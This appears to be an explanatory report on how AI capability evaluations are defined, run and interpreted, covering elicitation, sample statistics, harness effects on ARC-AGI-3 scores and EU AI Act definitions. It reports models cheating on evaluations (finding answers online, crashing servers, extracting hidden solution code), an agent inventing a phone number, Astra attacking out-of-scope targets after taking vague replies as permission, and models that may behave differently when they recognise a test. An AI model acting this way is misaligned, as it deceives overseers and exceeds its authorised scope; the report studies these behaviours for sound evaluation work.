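The Australian guidance uses "capability evaluation" in a broad sense, to mean finding a model's full range of abilities, so the vendor's medical exam would cover only a small part of one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts any test of performance on certain tasks, so the exam is a complete capability evaluation under its definition.

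Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, cite the definition by Xia and colleagues but use a looser one, in which a capability evaluation concerns what AI systems can and cannot do, from legal reasoning to deception. They exclude studies of a system's effects on people after deployment.

The narrower term "dangerous capability evaluation" became established through *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, a 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane and colleagues. They wanted developers to check general-purpose models for abilities that could cause extreme harm, such as hacking and manipulating people, and to evaluate separately whether a model tends to use such abilities harmfully.

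All these uses assume it is clear what it means for a model to have a capability. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they don't claim that models have intentions. They count a model as trying to do X if that best explains its output.

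They suggest testing this by varying the question. Suppose a model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, its answer should change when the evaluator replaces 23 with 24 and stay the same when the evaluator writes "plus" instead of the symbol. A model that a user has told to answer "57" to everything will fail the first check, so its correct answer is no evidence that it can add. A model that memorized the medical exam will similarly fail when given new questions.

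Under the definition, a refusal doesn't count as an attempt. If the specialists ask the vendor's model for help with a pathogen sixty times and it refuses every time, the refusals are not evidence that it lacks the ability.

Under this definition, a model has an ability if it would reliably succeed with some combination of prompt, settings and tools. One such combination is enough to show the ability. Proving its absence is much harder, because an evaluator would have to rule out every combination, and the procedure that Harding and Sharadin recommend tries only several. They also leave "reliably" flexible, since a single success may be cause for concern when the ability is harmful.

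*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items. On this view, a single failure is only an observation, because the wording may have been ambiguous or the scoring script may have parsed the answer incorrectly. A single success presumably proves little too. This definition suits a developer deciding what to train next, but a safety evaluator who has seen a model write working malware once shouldn't wait for a stable pattern.

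### Propensity and uplift

Capability covers whether the hospital's assistant can forge a prescription request. Propensity is how likely a model or system is to behave in a certain way, such as how often the assistant forges a request when a patient's relative asks for "the usual tablets". Two assistants could be equally good at forgery even if one complies with one in ten requests and the other never complies. An evaluator who counts refusals as failures will wrongly report that the second assistant is unable to forge a request.

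A human uplift study measures what people can do with an AI system's help. The UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, said its uplift evaluations assess how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks in real life, compared with existing tools such as internet search.

The uplift a model provides doesn't always match its capabilities. A model that gives accurate laboratory instructions provides little uplift if the same instructions are easy to find online. Conversely, Harding and Sharadin point out that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with the help of a model that can't create it on its own.

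Uplift studies also need many participants. Suppose 40 people attempt a task with a search engine and another 40 attempt it with both a search engine and an AI model. If 4 people succeed in the first group and 10 in the second, the estimated uplift is 15 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 31 points, so the result would be compatible with either no uplift or a very worrying amount.

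### Choosing an ability and building the tasks

Evaluators of dangerous abilities often begin by describing how harm could occur. For example, a criminal who has broken into a company's network still has to map it, gain access to more machines and take control of them. If a model could do this work alone, people without the skill could attack companies too. Evaluators can use this description to identify the ability to test and to choose tasks that test it.

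The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, used two kinds of task. One was capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, succeeded on 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

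These challenges test skills separately, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. The institute therefore built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

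The framework by Carro and colleagues lists the elements that a reader needs in order to understand such a test. It is descriptive and sets no order of work. Applied to the network attack, it gives this:

| Element | What it covers | The network attack |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation target | The capability, and the purpose of evaluating it | Attacking a corporate network autonomously, to assess the model's cyber capabilities |
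| Task | The form of the response, the steps and the interactions | 32 connected steps |
| Evaluated subject | The exact version, its settings, tools and budget | An early version of Mythos Preview with network access and up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) |
| System inputs | Test data and prompts | A simulated network, and explicit directions to attack it |
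| Evaluation instance | What counts as success, and who or what judges it | Completion of each step |
| Measurement | The metric and the baseline | Steps completed and full takeovers, compared with other models |
| Result analysis | Qualitative and statistical analysis | Comments on where the model got stuck, and the range across attempts, but no confidence interval for the success rate |

The missing confidence interval matters for how much anyone can conclude from three successes.

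### Bringing out what a model can do

After building the tasks and before running the final test, evaluators carry out elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that the test shows the abilities a model has. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common techniques, such as prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it a command line or internet access, generating several answers and choosing the best, and having several copies of the model criticize one another's work. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in the computing power used for training.

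Without elicitation, the specialists might conclude that a model can't plan a laboratory procedure when it only needed a clearer question. But elicitation can also make a model seem more capable than it is. An evaluator who tries a hundred prompts on the same twenty tasks and reports the best score makes the same mistake as engineers who choose a classifier's settings on its test data.

To prevent this, the Network recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets. The evaluator uses two to five tasks to learn how the model behaves, 70–80% to tune the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final result. These percentages are a starting point, and a very large collection can use a smaller share for tuning. The Network counts tuning on the final tasks among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

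The mistake distorts claims about success rates the most. If a heavily tuned prompt gets a model to write working malware even once, that shows that the model can write malware, provided that the evaluator didn't put part of the solution into the prompt.

The AI Security Institute says that identifying dangerous abilities requires evaluating a model at the upper limit of what it can do. The Network says that elicitation doesn't always have to aim for that limit, only for a level relevant to what the evaluator wants to measure. The two positions are compatible because the institute is concerned with dangerous abilities, while the Network's guidance also covers ordinary ones.

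The hospital's doctors, for example, will type short, hurried requests, so an evaluator who spends a week perfecting a prompt will measure better performance than the doctors will get. A week of prompting is more realistic in a test for malware, because a determined criminal might well spend that long. Attackers also differ, and the institute uses elicitation to represent a range of skills, expert knowledge and computing resources. A result for a well-funded team is weak evidence of what a teenager with a free account could do, so the evaluator should specify which attacker the test represents.

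The Network advises evaluators to start with a small batch, run each task several times and keep complete logs. They should record the model's version and settings, whether its safeguards were on, and which company's servers ran it. The same model may have materially different abilities on different providers' servers, for instance because one provider stores the parameters less precisely.

### What three successes in ten attempts establish

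Mythos Preview completed the takeover in three of ten attempts. Despite the seven failures, this is strong evidence that it could carry out the attack, because a model would not complete 32 connected steps by accident. Whether it could do so "reliably", as Harding and Sharadin's definition requires, depends on what success rate counts as reliable. For an attack that a criminal can repeat cheaply, 30% seems more than enough.

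The evidence for the 30% figure is itself weak. The exact 95% interval for 3 successes in 10 independent attempts runs from about 7% to 65%. A model with a true success rate of 7% would succeed three or more times in ten only about 2.5% of the time, and a model with a rate of 65% would succeed three or fewer times equally rarely. All the rates in between are reasonably compatible with the result.

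Even at the bottom of that range, just under 7% per attempt, a criminal with ten tries would have about an even chance of at least one takeover, so the choice of metric matters. The average success rate in the institute's test was 30%, but Mythos Preview scored 100% on a metric that counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds.

An attacker may not get ten tries in practice, though, because a failed attack could alert the company. The simulated network also had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would trigger an alarm. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable business networks that somebody had already gained access to. It couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

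A month later, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The observed success rate had doubled, but the interval for the new rate runs from about 26% to 88%. If both versions had the same true success rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. The newer version also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before, which is other evidence of improvement.

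An automatically recorded success may also be misleading. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used an AI tool to search its old test logs and found that models had looked up the answers to some hacking tasks on the internet. On other tasks, models had crashed the target server by overloading it instead of exploiting the intended weakness, and the scoring software had accepted this as a solution. Successes of this second kind appeared in at least 4.8% of the logs for one internal benchmark. On two public benchmarks, successes achieved by cheating appeared in well under 1% of the logs, though this figure is also a lower bound.

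A few false successes hardly affect an average over a thousand attempts, but a single false success among three attempts would change the result considerably. An evaluator with only a handful of attempts should therefore check the log of each success.

### What no success in sixty attempts establishes

Suppose the specialists try sixty times to get the hospital's assistant to forge a prescription request, and it never produces a usable forgery. If its true success rate per attempt is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 4.9%, so the specialists can state, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than 4.9%. (This is a one-sided bound. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of attempts, which gives 5%.)

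The assistant might still be able to forge requests. An ability with a 2% success rate would go unseen in sixty attempts about 30% of the time (0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30). At that rate, someone who could automatically retry a hundred times would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the bound to 1%, the specialists would need about 300 attempts without a success.

Sixty attempts are often worth less than sixty, as these cases show:

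| What the specialists did | Observations that count | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Made 60 independent attempts with the final prompt and settings | 60 | 4.9% |
| Used 45 of 60 tasks for tuning and 15 for the final test | 15 | 18% |
| Made 60 attempts, but the assistant refused 50 times | 10 | 26% |
| Tried 6 tasks ten times each, to draw conclusions about other tasks | 6 | 39% |

As with the medical exam, repeating the same tasks is no substitute for testing a wider range of them. The 39% in the last row is an upper bound on the share of similar tasks that the assistant can do, assuming the six tested are a random sample of such tasks. The bound in the third row also assumes that the refusals were unrelated to how difficult the requests were.

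More importantly, each bound holds only for the set-up tested. These sixty attempts cannot show what the assistant would do with a better prompt, a new tool or a larger token budget. The AI Security Institute gives an example with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. One set of hacking tasks included six that would take a human expert eight hours or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the model solved five of the six on every attempt, but not the sixth. Without the limit, it solved all six on every attempt. In a mid-2026 post, the institute reports more generally that raising the limit on computing changes the measured capability of AI agents.

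A model may also fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. In April, Mythos Preview couldn't complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The AI Security Institute warned that this didn't necessarily show weakness at industrial attacks, because the model had got stuck in sections involving ordinary IT. A month later, the newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The model had changed, so this doesn't prove that the April version had the ability, but anyone reassured by the April failure would have had to reconsider within weeks.

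### Looking for abilities that nobody planned

All the calculations so far concern an ability that somebody chose to test. To find others, evaluators need methods that leave room for surprise.

The AI Safety Institute brought in experts from many fields for red teaming and used the results of automated tests to decide where they should look. An expert can follow up an odd result immediately, which a fixed benchmark can't do. If the assistant imitates one doctor's style surprisingly well, the expert can ask it to imitate a second doctor, then to produce a signature, then a prescription. But experts mostly look for the risks they were trained to recognize, so a virologist could easily miss an assistant's ability to help with tax fraud.

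Models can do part of the search for unplanned capabilities. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025) uses one model as a "scientist" that designs families of tasks for another and summarizes the surprising results. This method can cover far more tasks than a few experts could, but the tasks are limited to those the first model can generate.

Evaluators can learn more from tests they have already run by reading the logs. In the NIST centre's tests, for example, the server crashes spoiled the measurement of the intended skill but also revealed that the models could find another way to disable a target. Logs remain useful even when scores no longer distinguish the best models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found signs of differing capability throughout the transcripts of benchmarks that models had nearly maxed out. In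 some fields, these signs were in the models' reasoning and tool use but not in their messages, so an evaluator who receives only the messages may miss them.

Open-world evaluations differ most from fixed benchmarks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) uses the term for evaluations on long, messy tasks in real settings, where evaluators judge performance mainly by studying a few attempts closely. It classifies evaluations by how open the setting is, how long and complex the task is, how many tasks there are, whether people may help with incidental obstacles, and whether evaluators rely on logs or on a score. No single feature is decisive, so an experiment can qualify even if it runs in an isolated test environment.

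In their own first experiment, the researchers asked an agent to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the bureaucracy around it, such as certificates, forms and a privacy policy. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent lost track of where to find its login details.

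The logs showed two behaviours that nobody had designed a test for and that the result "published" alone would not have shown. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent invented one, although it asked for help with the login details during the same run. This is a finding about propensity, although the evaluation was testing capability. The agent also noticed how much it was spending on checking the status of Apple's review. Without being told to economize, it reorganized the work and cut its running costs from $35 to $3 an hour.

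The researchers told the agent they were evaluating it. Models increasingly recognize tests and may behave differently in them, but Kapoor and colleagues argue that this is mainly a problem for evaluations of how a model tends to behave. An agent that publishes an app has shown that it can do so, whether or not it knew about the test. This seems right for successes, but it doesn't apply to failures, because a model that recognized a test and held back would look the same as one that lacked the ability.

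Open-world evaluations are more realistic, but they have significant limitations. The app experiment cost about $1,000, and an earlier one, in which agents wrote a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run), cost about $20,000, so researchers can't repeat them hundreds of times. With so few attempts, results can vary more between runs than between models, so the method is unsuitable for ranking models. When humans help, it can be unclear what the agent achieved itself. Success can also be a crude measure of quality. For example, Apple approved the app even though its sound switch does nothing.

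Kapoor and colleagues note that the logs of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, and that no analysis is certain to find everything of interest in them. They recommend publishing the logs so that others can examine them too.

Even if an evaluator combines all these methods and searches until nothing new turns up, the model may still have undiscovered abilities. Suppose a red team holds sixty independent sessions with a model and discovers no new dangerous ability. By the same calculation as before, the chance of a discovery per session is probably below 4.9%, but this does not limit how many abilities remain undiscovered. If the model had twenty undiscovered abilities, each with a 0.1% chance of coming to light in any session, the team would have about a 2% chance of a discovery per session and would find nothing in sixty sessions 30% of the time.

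More sessions would help the team find some abilities, but not one that appears only in a language nobody on the team speaks, or only with a tool that nobody has connected yet. The bank could at least sample from its own payments to test the fraud detector. No comparable list exists of everything a general-purpose model might do, so nobody can show that a finite search has covered the model's full range of abilities. A developer can also extend that range after the search by connecting the model to new software or training it further.

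## Why one result can fit more than one category

Connecting a model to new software can change its score on the same tasks. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, got two scores 37 points apart on one benchmark. Each score could count as a model evaluation, a system evaluation or a capability evaluation, depending on whose definitions the reader applies. Safeguards, the treatment of cheating and the company that hosts the model can also change what a result measures.

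### Two scores on the same games

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit. Players get no instructions and have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. The main difference between the harnesses is memory. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

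OpenAI had noticed the effect two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with that harness. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much output.

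The two headline scores for Astra also differ in reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. The 62.7% comes from the "max" setting and the 99.9% from "high". ARC Prize published results for every setting, which allows a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
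| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The harness made a large difference at every setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 34 points more with the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort with the Standard harness. Smaller differences are harder to interpret, because ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. Chance might explain why "high" beat "max" with the Provider Adapter, and perhaps even why "none" beat "low" with the Standard harness.

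OpenAI claims in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. In a footnote, the company says that its harness changes two settings to better match real-world performance, and that the changes don't specifically target this benchmark. According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares models under the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the memory features its own developer designed. The foundation believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the benchmark's games with the minimal interface. It calls Astra's results meaningful progress but doesn't claim that the model is AGI.

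Both readings are reasonable, but OpenAI's results table lists Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, and TNW reports that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. When both models use that harness, the gap is 54.9 points instead of 92.1. The other 37.2 points come from changing the set-up for Astra alone.

### How three sets of definitions classify the scores

| Definitions | 62.7% with the Standard harness | 99.9% with the Provider Adapter |
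|---|---|---|
| Australian guidance, 2025 | Model or system evaluation | Model or system evaluation |
| International Network, 2026 | Capability evaluation | Capability evaluation |
| Sun and colleagues, 2026 | Test of one system that contains Astra | Test of another system that contains Astra |

The Australian guidance allows "general benchmarks" for evaluating both models and systems, so the choice depends on whether the harness is measuring equipment or part of what is being measured. The two set-ups differ only in degree, since even the Standard harness stores notes for the model. The 62.7% is closer to a model evaluation because the interface is minimal, while the 99.9% is closer to a system evaluation because OpenAI builds the same memory features into its products.

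Neither score is comprehensive enough to be a capability evaluation in the Australian sense. ARC Prize describes its benchmark as tightly bounded in scope and format, with games that behave predictably and have fixed goals. The International Network uses the term more broadly, in a way that includes both scores. However, its guidance excludes agents, so it doesn't cover these games, in which Astra acts as an agent.

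Sun and colleagues draw the most useful boundary here between model and system, though they don't define kinds of evaluation. The harness is outside the model because it has no trained parameters. Every test runs on a system, so ARC Prize tested two systems containing the same model, Astra. Any statement about Astra alone is an inference from those tests.

A company could therefore correctly call the 99.9% result a "capability evaluation" in one country's terms but not in another's. NIST's ARIA pilot adds to the confusion by using "model testing" for tests of complete applications.

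### A model with its filters switched off

In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Astra in simulations, and switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are filters meant to block hacking. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a simulated attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5.

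AISI tested more than a bare model, because Astra could take actions in a simulated environment and receive replies. But the filters were off, so the test didn't cover the product that the public gets. Switching off a separate filter doesn't change the model's parameters, so any caution that OpenAI had trained into Astra was presumably still there.

This arrangement is meant to show what a model can do when nothing blocks it. AISI's *Incident Report*, which covers a different test in July, explains that the institute disables these filters to assess a model's maximum capability, and that the public doesn't get models in this form. OpenAI likewise says the July test was meant to measure "underlying capability". This matters in practice because somebody who stole the model's parameters could run them without the filters.

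The 29.2% figure supports some claims more strongly than others. It shows that Astra can complete such an attack in the simulation. It doesn't measure how skilled Astra is, because Astra may never have tried in many of the remaining 70.8% of runs.

The figure is also evidence of propensity, since the model went beyond its permitted scope, but the set-up influenced how often this happened. Astra often asked for permission, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval. A reply of "no" might have lowered the rate. When AISI changed the instructions to limit the test explicitly to a list of local targets, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. According to AISI, the main limitation is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently.

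As evidence about the product, 29.2% is weak. OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block this behaviour, and AISI had removed some of them.

One of OpenAI's own benchmarks shows how much a safeguard can matter. It consists of computer tasks that OpenAI selected to provoke misbehaviour, so a lower score is better. OpenAI published results with and without Auto-review, a safeguard that it builds around the model:

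| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Auto-review | 22.0% | 2.4% | 19.6 |
| With Auto-review | 4.3% | 1.8% | 2.5 |

Astra appears much safer than Sol without Auto-review, but a customer who uses both with Auto-review would notice a much smaller difference. The upper row is closer to a model evaluation and the lower row to a system evaluation, though OpenAI used the same tasks for both.

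### Three time horizons for one model

METR, a research organization that tests advanced AI models, measures ability by the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task duration at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. Duration here means how long the task takes a human expert, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

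The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, give the same tasks to an agent and fit a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. In a simple form of the curve, the chance of success on a task that takes people time *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ), where *h* is the horizon and *b* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

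Somebody first has to decide what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts:

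| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A hypothetical set of ten tasks shows why the rule for counting cheating matters so much. Each task takes an expert about 20 hours, and the agent solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator leaves those tasks out (four of seven) and 70% if cheating counts as success. Judging by these tasks, the 50% horizon is below 20 hours under the first rule and above 20 hours under the other two. Evaluators are also likely to have the least data on long tasks. When METR left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several informative long tasks.

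The three values support different claims. Counting cheating as failure measures how far the agent gets while following the rules. This may underestimate its ability, because an agent that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the agent passes the scoring software's checks by any means. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating probably removes difficult tasks more often than easy ones, which makes the agent look better.

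METR considers none of the three a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It relied partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks.

METR made these runs to measure capability, but the cheating rate is also a finding about propensity. METR notes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect the rate, so it doesn't describe the model alone. Sol isn't unusual in attempting to cheat, since every model that the AI Security Institute tested for this behaviour did so.

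### What the hosting company can change

Evaluators often access a model over the internet, on servers that someone else runs. They see its replies but may not see every change the host has made. The host could add a filter, store the parameters less precisely to save memory, or shorten the context (the amount of text the model can process at once).

Under Sun and colleagues' definitions, these changes affect different parts of the product. A filter adds a component to the system, and a shorter context changes the system's configuration. Lower precision changes the numbers that make up the model, even without retraining. An evaluator who reports a "model evaluation" may therefore have tested a slightly different model inside an unknown system.

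OpenAI's experiment with Sol gives some idea of how much lost context can matter. In that experiment, the harness discarded old messages and reasoning. A host that discarded them would probably cause similar confusion, and the evaluator could then mistake a memory problem for a lack of ability.

A hidden filter can also distort the score on an ordinary exam. Suppose the hospital's vendor runs its 200 medical questions through a hosted model that would answer 182 correctly without a filter. The host's filter blocks 12 questions about overdoses, including 11 that the model would have answered correctly. The score falls from 91% to 85.5%, although the model's medical knowledge hasn't changed. An evaluator who counts refusals separately would notice the filter's effect.

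Replacing a refused answer also changes what is being tested. In its launch post, OpenAI gives Claude Fable 5.1, a model from its competitor Anthropic, a score of 58.1% on a health benchmark. According to a footnote, OpenAI used another Anthropic model, Opus 5, as a fallback when the provider refused a request. The score may therefore include answers from Opus 5, and readers can't tell how many without a count of the refusals. Using the fallback is reasonable for a claim about a service that switches models in the same way, but misleading for a claim about Fable 5.1 alone.

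Even the developer's own service can come in several versions. OpenAI warns that its test results may differ slightly from ChatGPT's output because the system prompts and tools are different. It also says that the version of Sol in ChatGPT's chat function isn't quite the same as the one it offers to programmers. Openly available models raise a similar problem because ARC Prize uses another provider's public service if the creator doesn't offer one. An evaluator can check for differences by repeating a small, fixed set of questions on several hosts and dates, or by running an open model on their own computers.

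### Eight facts that a report should state

These cases suggest a list of facts that would let a reader categorize a result without relying on its label. The right-hand column applies the list to Astra's higher score on ARC-AGI-3.

| Fact | Why a reader needs it | Astra's 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Version | OpenAI gave METR two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, the final one and a "railfree" one | GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort |
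| Harness | At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 98.6% with another | Provider Adapter |
| Tools | With a place to run code, Astra wrote its own maze solver for one game | No code execution or web search, by ARC Prize's default |
| Safeguards | Auto-review cut Sol's rate of misbehaviour on OpenAI's benchmark from 22.0% to 4.3% | Not stated, but unlikely to matter for puzzle games |
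| Budget | AISI found that raising the limit on computing changes what agents appear able to do | $18,817 for a single run |
| Task selection | A model can do well on one kind of task and badly on another | Games that ARC Prize doesn't publish |
| Scoring rule | Sol's time horizon ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours | Efficiency of actions, compared with people |
| Claim | The same figure can support one statement but not another | OpenAI: the benchmark is saturated. ARC Prize: progress, but not AGI |

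A report should name the host alongside the version. If the model used tools, it also helps to know which tools the human testers had when they set the baseline. ARC Prize's human testers couldn't run code, so the foundation treats results with code execution as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

The budget entry should give the amount spent as well as the limit. ARC Prize's testing policy caps each run at $10,000, but the twelve published costs for Astra range from $17,332 to $49,791. Although the foundation may have made an exception or changed its practice, a reader who relied on the policy would underestimate the cost.

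Task selection can even reverse a comparison. OpenAI tested whether models go beyond their authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. In AISI's simulations, Astra overstepped more often than Sol, at 29.2% to 6.3%. AISI used a pre-release version of Astra, which may explain part of the disagreement, but the tests also gave the models different opportunities to overstep. Neither test alone can establish whether Astra generally stays within its limits more reliably than Sol.

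Time horizons also vary by subject. In January, METR (2026) noted that horizons for visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks. If the same ratio held for Sol, its 11.3-hour horizon would fall to between 7 and 17 minutes on visual computer tasks. Readers therefore need to know the subject to interpret a time horizon.

The list is most useful for comparing the claim with the other seven facts. If the claim is that Astra is better than Sol, the harness, tools, safeguards and budget should be the same or equally suitable for both. If the claim is about ChatGPT, they should match those in ChatGPT. A claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability requires evidence that no filter, tight budget or poor harness was hiding it.

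NIST's documentation draft of July 2026 covers models and datasets, whereas the eight facts describe a single result. The version fits in a document about a model, and the tasks fit in one about a dataset. But the harness, tools, safeguards and budget belong to a particular test, and they can change while the model and dataset stay the same. Neither ARC-AGI-3 score, 62.7% or 99.9%, is an adequate summary on its own, so each score in a model document needs its own list of the eight facts.

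NIST's separate draft on automated benchmarks is closer to this purpose. It recommends documenting the claim and the task selection for each evaluation, and a detailed test protocol could cover most of the rest. A developer would benefit from using both drafts, this one for each test and the other for the model.

### Standard or tailored set-ups

An evaluator who knows what to report still has to choose a set-up. A standard set-up makes models easier to compare, while one tailored to a particular model usually shows more of what that model can do.

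ARC Prize originally allowed no custom harnesses on its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, without the human intelligence that goes into task-specific software. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a known game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. The first score evidently depended heavily on software that suited only that game.

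OpenAI objects that a uniform interface can be unfair in a different way. It trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and sells them with that feature on, so a harness that discards this reasoning is testing them under conditions that are rare in actual use.

OpenAI seems right about Astra's ability. Retaining the reasoning and condensing the history give the model no information about any particular game, unlike a harness that people built for one. The 99.9% is therefore good evidence that Astra can solve these games when it has a working memory.

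OpenAI is less convincing when it recommends the same settings for comparing models. Competitors have memory features too, and if each model is tested with its own company's features, the better score may come from the better software. That comparison suits a customer choosing between finished products, but it doesn't show which model is better. When OpenAI compared Astra with competitors on computer safety, it used a generic harness without its usual additional protections, and gave fairness as the reason.

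For dangerous abilities, the greater risk is usually that a standard set-up makes a model look too weak. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had expected to withstand every model released that year. With its safeguards disabled, GPT-6.2 Astra took control in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI said the results showed only the models' minimum capabilities, because a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could improve performance, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

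The score is a minimum only under the conditions of the test. A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and no human defenders responded. The models might do better with more help, but they might do worse against a correctly configured network with an active security team. Evaluators can't treat a score as a lower limit for real attacks just because better prompting could have raised it.

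The best test set-up depends on the claim the result is meant to support. A standard harness is better for ranking models or following progress over time, as long as it doesn't disable something one of the models needs. Testing for dangerous abilities calls for a tailored set-up, with separate tasks for tuning and the final test. A hospital deciding whether to buy an assistant should test the configuration its doctors will use, even if another one would score higher.

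Comparing scores from both kinds of set-up also shows how much a model depends on the software around it. ARC Prize now plans to report results from both harnesses, with clear labels. The cost may deter smaller evaluators, since Astra's best runs with the two harnesses cost about $45,000 in total.

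## How European Union law divides the evaluations

European Union law requires some AI evaluations, and the distinction between a model and a system determines which company must carry them out. The AI Act of 2024 places one set of duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models and another on companies that provide high-risk systems. When one company builds a hiring tool on another's model, both sets can apply to the same product.

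### The Act's definitions

The European Commission's *Article 3* page lists the Act's 68 definitions. The definition of an AI system is almost the same as the OECD's revised one. A general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks and be built into many different products. A general-purpose AI system is based on such a model and can itself serve a variety of purposes.

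ChatGPT is therefore a general-purpose AI system, and the language model inside it is a general-purpose AI model. A tool that only ranks job applicants is an AI system but not a general-purpose one, even if it contains the same model.

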